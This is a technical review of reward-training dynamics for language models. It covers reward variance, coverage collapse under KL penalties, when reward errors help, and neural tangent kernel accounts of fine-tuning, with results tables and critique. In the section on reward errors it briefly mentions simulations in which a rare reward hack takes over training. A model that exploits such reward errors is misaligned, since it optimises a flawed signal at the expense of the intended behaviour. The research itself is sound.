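With exact gradients and one logit per answer, a training step adds $\eta\,p_i(r_i - J)$ to the logit of answer $i$. Progress stalls when this product is tiny for every answer that could improve the policy. This happens if the policy's usual answers all score about the same, so that $r_i - J$ is close to zero, or if the policy almost never gives the best answer, so that its $p_i$ is close to zero. The first problem can arise even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly, and the second even when the starting model often gives the best answer.

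### When the likely answers all score alike

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over answers that the policy itself samples:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - J)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

In the last expression, $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples, so the variance measures how far apart the reward model places the answers that actually turn up. To see why it matters, write the policy gradient with the average reward as baseline and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

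$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[(r(y) - J)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r(y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\|^2}$$

With separate logits, the second root is at most 1, so the gradient's norm is at most the standard deviation of the reward. In a network, the second root depends on the architecture and the length of the answers, but the gradient still vanishes as the reward's variance goes to zero.

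A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. Their theorem covers language models trained in the limit of very small steps. The time until the expected reward on a prompt rises by a fixed amount is at least

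$$c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r_{\text{RM}}$ the reward model, and $c$ a factor that depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. It is fairly weak, since a variance a thousand times lower lengthens the guaranteed delay only tenfold.

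### Accurate reward models that slow training down

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. This ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time and a third almost never, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.99 and −1 has perfect accuracy, but the logits of the two common answers move by $0.0025\,\eta$ per step under the reward model, compared with $0.25\,\eta$ under the true reward. A learning rate a hundred times higher would make up for this, but it would also multiply the updates on prompts where the scores are already well separated. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels the effect prompt by prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't describe GRPO directly, but Razin and colleagues report that its implications also hold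 in GRPO runs.

For separate logits, they prove that whatever the starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given improvement in true reward take arbitrarily long. Another reward model achieves the same improvement in a time of order $1/\pi_0(y)$ by scoring one good answer $y$ far above all the others. The order of the others hardly matters, and this model ranks at most a fraction $2/n$ of the pairs correctly when there are $n$ possible answers. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models give fast training and others slow, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

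The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with ranked answers. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Five new reward models learned from its preferences and differed only in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores together. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them:

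| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

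Training used RLOO for six epochs, with three runs per reward model. The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did, although ArmoRM supplied the true reward. With longer training, the true reward under the learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

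After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy alone had a correlation with the rise in the true reward of −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the rise in the true reward, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was built solely to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so results from those five can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The evidence for variance comes mainly from the squeezed model and ArmoRM's slow start.

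The same reward model can suit one policy and not another, because the variance is an average over the policy's own answers. The proof uses two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. If a policy almost never produces the answer a reward model favours, nearly all its answers get the same low score, so the variance is close to zero. In runs with several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models and four public reward models, the reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward used for training, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

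### Losing the best answer while the reward rises

The theorem on variance concerns reward models that separate the likely answers poorly at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training can also stall after a good start. They measure the quality of a policy by its response coverage:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

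Here $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ with the highest possible reward. For one prompt, the fraction is the average number of samples needed to get such an answer, so a larger value means worse coverage. If the best answer has probability 1/6, then $\mathcal{C} = 6$, and sampling 13 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a 91% chance of getting the best answer.

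For every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a task with one prompt and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}} \le 6$ on which it isn't. The policy has a separate logit for each answer, and training follows the exact gradient with a fixed learning rate $\eta \le 1/5$. A KL penalty toward the base model may have any strength $\beta$, including zero. If the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from step $T$ onward, then at some earlier step $t$

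$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} = \exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}}{\eta\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of this order" and $\Omega$ means "at least of this order", up to constant factors. The average reward rises throughout the phase in which coverage deteriorates, so this deterioration, which the paper calls coverage collapse, can't be detected from the reward curve. Earlier lower bounds for exact gradients and separate logits were larger the rarer the best answer was at the start, and were modest when it was common.

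In the construction, the best answer earns 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A runner-up earns $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and starts at 1/3. About $1/\varepsilon$ worthless answers share the remaining half. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the average reward is 0.49, so the first step without a penalty raises the logit of the best answer by $0.085\,\eta$ and that of the runner-up by $0.16\,\eta$. Each worthless answer is so rare that its logit falls by only about $0.0025\,\eta$. The runner-up's probability then grows mostly because its own logit rises, which lowers the probability of the worthless answers and the best answer alike. Under the same equations with very small steps, the best answer's probability falls to about 5% by the time the average reward reaches 0.91, and below 1% when it passes 0.96.

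At that point the gradient has almost vanished, although the policy is giving the wrong answer. The known convergence guarantees for softmax policies have the form

$$J^\star - J(\pi_t) \le c\,\max_y \frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\,\|\nabla J(\pi_t)\|$$

where $\pi^\star$ is an optimal policy. A tiny gradient therefore implies a near-optimal reward only if the policy still gives the best answers reasonably often.

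### Why the penalty acts too late

A penalty toward the base model seems designed to prevent such a loss, but its strength $\beta$ also determines the optimal policy, for which the odds of the runner-up against the best answer are $2e^{-3\varepsilon/\beta}$. That policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward only if $\beta$ is at most $3\varepsilon/\ln 4$, or about $2.2\,\varepsilon$. A stronger penalty would protect the best answer but keep the policy from ever getting that close to the best reward.

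A penalty this weak corrects very little. When the odds of the best answer against the runner-up have fallen by a factor $k$, the penalty adds $\beta \ln k$ to the best answer's effective reward relative to the runner-up's. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a hundredfold fall adds about 0.01. The gradient multiplies this small correction by the best answer's probability, which has also become small. Because the correction grows only with the logarithm of $k$, the odds must fall by an exponentially large factor before the penalty can reverse the decline.

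### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse keeps the penalty strong and moves the reference. Training runs in rounds. Each round takes the latest policy $\pi_t$ as the new reference, solves the problem of maximizing reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$, and passes the result on to the next round. They call the scheme approximate policy mirror descent, because an exact solution of each round is a mirror descent step. After $t$ exact rounds,

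$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J^\star - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta \log \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}}{t}$$

Every round raises the odds of the best answer relative to every other answer, so coverage never gets worse. The final policy is also the optimum of a single problem with the original reference and the weaker penalty $\beta/t$, so the resets change only how training reaches that policy.

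Real training solves each round only approximately, and errors could build up. The central theorem allows a KL error of up to $1/(64\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}\,T^2 \log(eT))$ in each of $T$ rounds. The final reward then still satisfies nearly the same bound, and on most prompts (at least 82% for 1,000 rounds), every policy during training gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model. The allowed error is very small, about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for 1,000 rounds and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}} = 6$, whereas practical runs commonly take one to four gradient steps per round.

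Guarantees that count every gradient step require a simpler model than a language model. In a softmax linear policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$, where the features $\phi$ are fixed and training changes only the weights $\theta$. The proofs also assume that the reward is a linear function of the same features. Under these assumptions, a version of PPO with resets and no clipping comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward using

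$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}B^3}{\varepsilon^3}\right) \text{ gradient steps} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}B^3 d}{\varepsilon^3}\right) \text{ samples,}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $B$ measures the size of the features and the reward weights, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. This algorithm reuses one batch within each round. A variant that draws new answers from the current policy at every step has the same kind of guarantee, so the benefit comes from the strong penalty and the resets and doesn't depend on reusing samples.

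A second version adds PPO's clipping. Its guarantee covers more general policies but bounds only the number of samples needed, and it assumes that some optimizer solves each clipped problem well enough. Clipping limits how much a few very large probability ratios can distort an estimate from a finite batch, but it doesn't make the optimization problem easier, and the proof also needs the KL penalty. The theorem's clipping range is very wide, roughly 0.14 to 7.4 for the ratio of whole-answer probabilities. Both versions use raw rewards instead of advantages, so they resemble GRPO without its group average and normalization.

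The paper proves similar results for methods that fit $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ to the reward minus a baseline, as the developers of the Kimi language models do. It also argues that online DPO, which samples from the current policy but keeps the original reference, is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum as the fixed-penalty problem. A shared optimum is not enough to show this, because two update rules can take different paths to the same optimum, and the lower bound concerns the path of the ordinary policy gradient.

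### How far the lower bound reaches

The lower bound shows that good initial coverage can't guarantee fast training. It doesn't show how often training is slow. The full proof gives explicit constants, from which one can work out what it guarantees with $\eta = 0.2$:

| Target $\varepsilon$ | Largest $\mathcal{C}$ along the way, with a suitable penalty | Steps with a suitable penalty | Steps without a penalty |
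|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 1.7 | at least 1 | at least 17 |
| 0.001 | more than 390 | at least 680 | at least $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | more than $10^{10}$ | at least $6 \times 10^{10}$ | about $10^{270}$ or more |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the theorem's bound is almost uninformative, although the actual dynamics may be much slower than the bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ no run could finish. The lost reward is small in both cases, because a policy stuck on the runner-up falls short of the best reward by only $3\varepsilon$, or 0.003 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. That policy is good enough for many purposes, unless the small difference in reward reflects something important, such as a rare but serious mistake.

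To make the effect visible, Huang and colleagues lowered the runner-up's reward to 0.8 and the best answer's starting probability to 1/16. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, training with a fixed reference first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520. These savings are useful but far from exponential.

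Neither the bound nor the simulation includes sampling noise, shared parameters or more than one prompt. Noise could help or hurt learning. A lucky batch early on might put the best answer ahead of the runner-up, but a policy that gives the best answer once in $10^{10}$ samples will in practice never produce it again. The paper predicts that collapse will persist in realistic training but doesn't prove it.

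The definition of coverage fits some rewards better than others. With a checker, $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ contains every correct answer. With a learned reward model, whose scores almost never tie, it usually contains a single string, and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is then extremely large for any long answer. An extension of the theorem avoids this by comparing the trained policy with any chosen policy that the base model covers well. Human feedback raises a second difficulty, because the fixed reference is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, and each reset weakens that constraint. When DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, was trained, the reference was reset when the reward model was retrained, which deals with both problems at once.

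### Which reward errors do harm

In coverage collapse, the trouble comes from a correct reward for an answer that is merely good. A wrong reward could therefore help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out when, using softmax linear policies, one prompt and exact gradients with very small steps. They sort errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error in the training reward | Effect |
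|---|---|
| A poor answer scores above the best one | Harmful: training can settle on the poor answer |
| A poor answer that starts out likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| A wrong score lies below the policy's starting average | Usually none, unless the answer is the best one |
| An answer that is very unlikely at the start gets a wrong score | Almost none for a limited time |
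| A mediocre answer that starts out likelier than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: training no longer stalls on it |

A reward error has little effect if it leaves the answer's training reward below the starting average. Exact gradient training never lowers the average training reward, so the answer's advantage stays negative and its own contribution to the gradient pushes its logit down throughout training. Errors on unlikely answers also have little effect, because the gradient multiplies them by a small probability. But the guarantee for unlikely answers weakens exponentially with training time, so it is consistent with Geodesic's simulations, in which a rare hack eventually takes over.

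The beneficial case rests on a theorem with three levels of reward. When training uses the true reward, the time to get close to the best answer $y_\star$ is at least of order $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13}$. When the mediocre answer instead receives the lowest reward, the time is at most of order $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$. The ratio of these bounds grows without limit as $\pi_0(y_\star)$ shrinks, but only by a factor of about 3 when the probability falls a millionfold. The theorem also assumes that the policy already gives the mediocre answer more than 88% of the time.

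The true reward has higher variance at the start than the altered one, so choosing between them by initial reward variance would favour the true reward, even though learning from it is slower. Training stalls later, once the policy has concentrated on the mediocre answer and nearly all its samples score the same. Coverage of the best answer and reward variance then collapse together, which connects the two causes of slow learning.

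Shang and colleagues used the classification to change how they measure a reward model's accuracy. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared both measures with the gain in true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting examples by how likely the policy was to produce the answers, which the theory also suggests, didn't consistently help.

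A second experiment tested partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward allowed it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded on an uneven pair and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the model never follows both instructions, the all-or-nothing reward has zero variance and the model learns nothing from it. Partial credit removes this cause of slow learning by restoring the variance, but it introduces the other cause, a mediocre answer on which the model can stall.

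A mediocre answer's effect on learning the best one also depends on how similar the two are. In a softmax linear policy, an update on one answer changes the logit of another in proportion to the inner product of their features. If the two answers' inner product is negative, each step toward the mediocre answer lowers the best answer's logit, and Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows and that the policy may never reach the best answer. If it is positive, learning the mediocre answer also raises the best answer's logit, and when the two are extremely similar, reaching the best answer may require giving credit to the mediocre one.

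## The neural tangent kernel account of a single update

The features that link the answers of a softmax linear policy stay fixed during training. A neural network has no such fixed features, because training can change every layer. For a small enough step, however, the gradients of its logits with respect to the current parameters can be used as features. The inner products between these gradients form the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), which describes how an update on one prompt changes the logits on another.

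### One gradient step in three factors

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a product of three matrices to express how one gradient step on an input $x_u$ changes a model's predictions on another input $x_o$. Suppose first that each input calls for a single token, so $z(x)$ is a vector of $V$ logits. The matrix $J(x) = \partial z(x)/\partial\theta$ holds the gradients of these logits, with one row per token and one column per parameter.

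By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $J(x_u)^\top \mathcal{G}$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$. The rest follows in three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta\theta &= -\eta\, J(x_u)^\top \mathcal{G}(x_u) \\
\Delta z(x_o) &\approx J(x_o)\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u), \qquad \mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u) = J(x_o)J(x_u)^\top \\
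\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) &= -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u) + O(\eta^2)
\end{aligned}
$$

The curly letter keeps the matrix $\mathcal{A}$ apart from the advantage $A$.

The factor $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. In supervised fine-tuning on token $y$, it equals $\pi(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The entry for the trained token is therefore −0.01 if that token already has probability 0.99, and −0.99 if it has probability 0.01. A policy gradient multiplies the same vector by the advantage, so when advantages are equal, low-probability tokens produce a larger $\mathcal{G}$. Text the model did not generate usually contains more of these tokens than its own text does.

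The factor $\mathcal{K}$ is the eNTK, a $V \times V$ matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ measures how far a push on logit $j$ at $x_u$ moves logit $i$ at $x_o$. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls it the similarity between the two inputs. This similarity depends on the network and can change as the parameters change.

The factor $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(\cdot \mid x_o)^\top$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts from each logit's change the average change under the current policy:

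$$\Delta \log \pi_i = \Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi_j\, \Delta z_j$$

A token can therefore become more likely although its logit has fallen, provided that the other logits have fallen further on average.

When a policy has a separate logit for each answer, $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix for a prompt paired with itself and zero for two different prompts. Everything a network adds to these dynamics in a single small step comes from the entries of $\mathcal{K}$ that are zero for such a policy.

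Ren and Sutherland expand the log-probability in the parameters and keep only the linear part. The $O(\eta^2)$ term is the remainder, which is quadratic in $\Delta\theta$, and $\Delta\theta$ is proportional to $\eta$. Part of the remainder comes from the curvature of the softmax and part from the curvature of the network, since logits are not linear functions of the parameters. Their bound on the remainder is $\eta^2 \|J(x_u)\|^2$ times an unspecified constant that depends on how strongly the log-probabilities curve. The formula is therefore exact for infinitely small steps, but the proof does not show how small a practical step has to be.

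### A case with three tokens

Suppose the network applies one trained layer to a fixed feature vector, $z(x) = W\phi(x)$, where every $\phi(x)$ has length 1. The gradient of logit $i$ then involves only row $i$ of $W$, so $\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)$ is the identity matrix times $\phi(x_o)\cdot\phi(x_u)$, the cosine similarity of the two prompts' feature vectors.

Take a similarity of 0.6 and $\eta = 0.1$, and train on token $a$, which has probability 0.2 on the trained prompt. Its entry in $\mathcal{G}$ is −0.8, so its logit on the other prompt rises by $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.048$. With two more tokens in the vocabulary, the whole update looks like this:

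| Token | Probability on the trained prompt | Logit change on the other prompt | Probability on the other prompt, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (trained) | 0.2 | +0.048 | 0.1000 | 0.1069 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | −0.030 | 0.6000 | 0.5930 |
| $c$ | 0.3 | −0.018 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |

The model was not trained on the second prompt, but all three token probabilities for that prompt changed. Token $c$'s probability rose slightly even though its logit fell, because the average logit under the policy fell more, by 0.0186.

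In the same example, the first-order formula becomes inaccurate when the learning rate is larger. With $\eta = 1$ it predicts that the log-probability of $a$ rises by 0.666 and that of $c$ by 0.006. The true changes are +0.635 and −0.025, so the prediction for $a$ is still close but the prediction for $c$ has the wrong sign. The tenfold increase in the learning rate made the error about 120 times larger. All of this error comes from the softmax, because the logits here are linear in $W$. In a deep network the logits are not linear in the weights, which would add further error.

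Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the role of $\mathcal{K}$ with a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label 4 on other images of 4s. It also raised the probability of that label on similar-looking 9s, where it is wrong, and hardly changed the predictions on digits that looked different. These side effects accumulated over many epochs. On images of 4s, the trained network gave the label 9 a noticeably higher probability than most other wrong labels. The pairs 5 and 3, and 8 and 5, showed a similar pattern.

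### From single tokens to whole answers

Since each token's logits depend on the answer so far, Ren and Sutherland treat the prompt and the answer together as the input, $\chi = (x, y)$. A causal mask, which is a standard part of these models, keeps later tokens from affecting earlier predictions, so one pass over the text gives the logits at every position. For position $m$ of the observed answer and positions $l$ of the trained one, the formula becomes

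$$\big[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)\big]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathcal{A}_m(\chi_o)\, \mathcal{K}_{ml}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, \mathcal{G}_l(\chi_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

Every token of the trained answer contributes to the change at every position of the observed answer. The change in the observed answer's log-probability is the sum of the changes in the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Because $\mathcal{K}$ now depends on the answers as well as the prompts, training on one answer to a question changes the probability of another answer to the same question, by an amount that depends on how the two answers are related. Training can also change an answer's probability under a prompt it doesn't belong to. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned five small models on example answers and tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of responses, including the training answer, paraphrases of it, answers to other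 training questions and scrambled words. Answers to other training questions kept gaining probability, although no example paired them with the prompt being tested. Good paraphrases of the right answer gained much less and later lost probability.

The wording of the texts helps explain this result. The misplaced answer shares every answer token with one of the training examples and differs only in the prompt, whereas a paraphrase shares the meaning but few of the words. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same mechanism causes hallucinations in which a model answers one question with a phrase or fact it learned from the answer to another. They call this explanation hypothetical, and the probability curves alone don't establish that it accounts for the hallucinations users see.

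They also state that their analysis does not carry over directly to RLHF or PPO, because it relies on teacher forcing, where the model computes its logits on a given text rather than one it is still writing. A footnote exempts implementations that use teacher forcing. Policy-gradient training ordinarily uses teacher forcing, because it samples the answers first and then differentiates their log-probabilities as fixed text. The formula holds for one such step, with each $\mathcal{G}_l$ multiplied by the advantage, but it leaves out how the step changes which answers the policy will sample next. Ren's thesis extends the framework to GRPO.

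The formula is nearly impossible to evaluate in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one block $\mathcal{K}_{ml}$ has 2.5 billion entries, and a pair of hundred-token answers has 10,000 blocks. Researchers therefore measure a few summaries of the kernel, or infer it from changes in the output. To describe more than one step, they also need an assumption about how the kernel changes, and the literature contains three quite different ones.

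### A constant kernel in very wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018. They proved that the kernel stays constant throughout training in a randomly initialized network whose layers become infinitely wide. Roughly, a network with very many parameters can fit its data while each parameter hardly changes, so the gradients hardly change either. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

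A constant kernel makes some training problems exactly solvable. With a squared loss and very small steps, the vector $e$ of errors on the training examples obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\mathcal{K}e, \qquad e(t) = \exp(-\mathcal{K}t)\, e(0)$$

up to a constant factor in the time scale. Each eigenvector of $\mathcal{K}$ is a pattern of errors, and the network corrects it at a rate given by the eigenvalue.

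This solution does not hold under a softmax, because $\mathcal{G}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ depend on the current probabilities. Policies with separate logits have a constant kernel, but they still stall, lose their best answers and widen the probability gap between equally good ones. So even if a language model's kernel were approximately constant, its behaviour under reward training would not be simple.

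The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the eNTK from the infinite-width kernel. The eNTK is a finite matrix computed for particular inputs at the current parameters, while the infinite-width kernel arises only in a limit over random networks. Ren and Sutherland's one-step formula uses the eNTK and needs no assumption about width. The 2018 theorem concerns random starting weights, so it doesn't by itself cover training that starts from a pretrained network.

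### A nearly constant kernel during fine-tuning

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues extended the theory to pretrained models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They proved that fine-tuning a transformer can follow kernel dynamics under certain conditions, including a prompt that makes the new task resemble what the model already does. In experiments, they found kernel dynamics on some tasks but not others, according to Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026).

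Rahimi Afzal and colleagues don't assume that fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. They add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ that holds the parameters near their pretrained values $\theta_0$, and then compare the result with the linearized model

$$\bar f(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\bar\theta - \theta_0)$$

Training this model is equivalent to training with the kernel frozen at its initial value. For a squared loss and very small steps, they prove that the fine-tuned model's parameters stay within a distance of their starting values proportional to $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. This bound levels off as training time $t$ grows, but their bound on the difference between the two models' outputs eventually grows in proportion to $t$, and becomes proportional to $t^2$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

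The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it with LoRA, which learns a small low-rank correction to the weights. The two tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a review is positive (SST-2). In the table, "moved" is the distance between the parameters and their pretrained values, and "gap" is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and the linearized model:

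| Penalty $\lambda$ | CoLA: moved | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: moved | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A penalty of $\lambda = 10$ brings the fine-tuned model closer to the linearized one and barely lowers accuracy. But the penalty reduces the gap between the two models much less than it reduces the distance the fine-tuned model moves. On CoLA, the strongest penalty cuts the movement by 71% but the gap by only 28%, and it lowers accuracy by five points. On SST-2, the run without a penalty moved furthest but ended with a smaller gap than the runs with $\lambda$ of 1 or 0.1. Its KL divergence from its linearized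 counterpart was 0.54. If this is an average per review, it is as large as the divergence between a model that is certain of a label and one that gives that label a probability of 58%.

The title therefore claims more than these results support. They show that penalizing parameter movement makes fine-tuning more nearly linear, and that ordinary fine-tuning of this model is noticeably nonlinear. The paper says that its linearity analysis covers only the penalized version. The theorems also require the outputs to vary smoothly with the parameters, but the paper's check of this assumption measures how the outputs vary with the input.

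A further result concerns the condition number of the kernel, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both. A high ratio means that training corrects some patterns of error far more slowly than others. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it from 32 examples before training. With the same weights trained on each of four tasks, a lower ratio went with higher accuracy:

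| Task | Condition number | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 39 | 88.2% |
| IMDb reviews | 9.6 | 89.5% |

Four tasks that differ in many ways provide weak evidence. Within the IMDb task, changing which weights were trained changed the condition number from 9.6 to 5,899 but changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The researchers respond that such comparisons are fair only if the added constant changes with the choice of weights.

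All this evidence comes from classification with labelled examples. RLHF also keeps the policy near its starting point, but its KL penalty measures change in the output distribution, not distance in parameters. A policy can move far in parameter space while the KL divergence stays small, so the bounds don't transfer to RLHF.

### A stable ranking of influence

Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of training on $x_u$ over all other inputs $x_o$ is "relatively stable", which is weaker than assuming a constant kernel. The kernel may grow, shrink or change shape, so long as the inputs that a given example affects most remain roughly the same.

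They tested the assumption on MNIST. For 200 images, 20 of each digit, they computed the kernel between every pair after each epoch and measured its size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first 30 or so epochs were messy. After that, the average norm still changed considerably, but the ranking of digits by how strongly a given digit influenced them stayed much the same. Late in training, the phase they consider closest to fine-tuning, the kernel changed far less from one epoch to the next than at the beginning.

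For language models they could not afford this computation, so they tracked

$$\frac{\|\Delta \log \pi\|^2}{\|\mathcal{A}\|^2\,\|\mathcal{G}\|^2} \;\le\; \eta^2\, \|\mathcal{K}\|^2$$

where the left side needs only the model's outputs. Its values for different types of responses kept fairly stable relations to one another, both in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO.

This second check is much weaker than the first. A lower bound can stay constant while the kernel changes, if the alignment between the three factors changes too. The inequality also comes from the first-order formula, so the test assumes that the second-order term is negligible. In addition, a norm has no sign, so it can't show whether training raises or lowers a probability. In the same runs, training on ordinary sentences had a large influence on scrambled ones, and only a separate measure of direction showed that it lowered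 their probability. An argument about which answers gain and which lose needs the signs to be stable too. That matters most for preference pairs, where a positive and a negative push act at once and can produce the squeezing effect, a shift of probability to the output that is already the most likely.

### What the kernel picture leaves out

The oldest objection to the constant kernel is that it rules out feature learning. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel but objects that, once it is frozen, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the outcome, and concludes that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly defends the constant kernel by defining features that do evolve in the lazy regime and that capture correlations between data points. This shows that predictions in that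 regime can have interesting structure, but the kernel is still frozen. The objection is weaker for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because pretraining has already built most of the features, but how much weaker is an empirical question. The objection doesn't apply to the one-step formula, which uses the kernel at the current parameters.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language model training uses Adam or AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step using the history of its gradients. On the first step, Adam reduces almost exactly to sign descent, $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$. Malladi and colleagues therefore derived a kernel for sign descent, and found that fine-tuning with sign descent performed about as well as with Adam.

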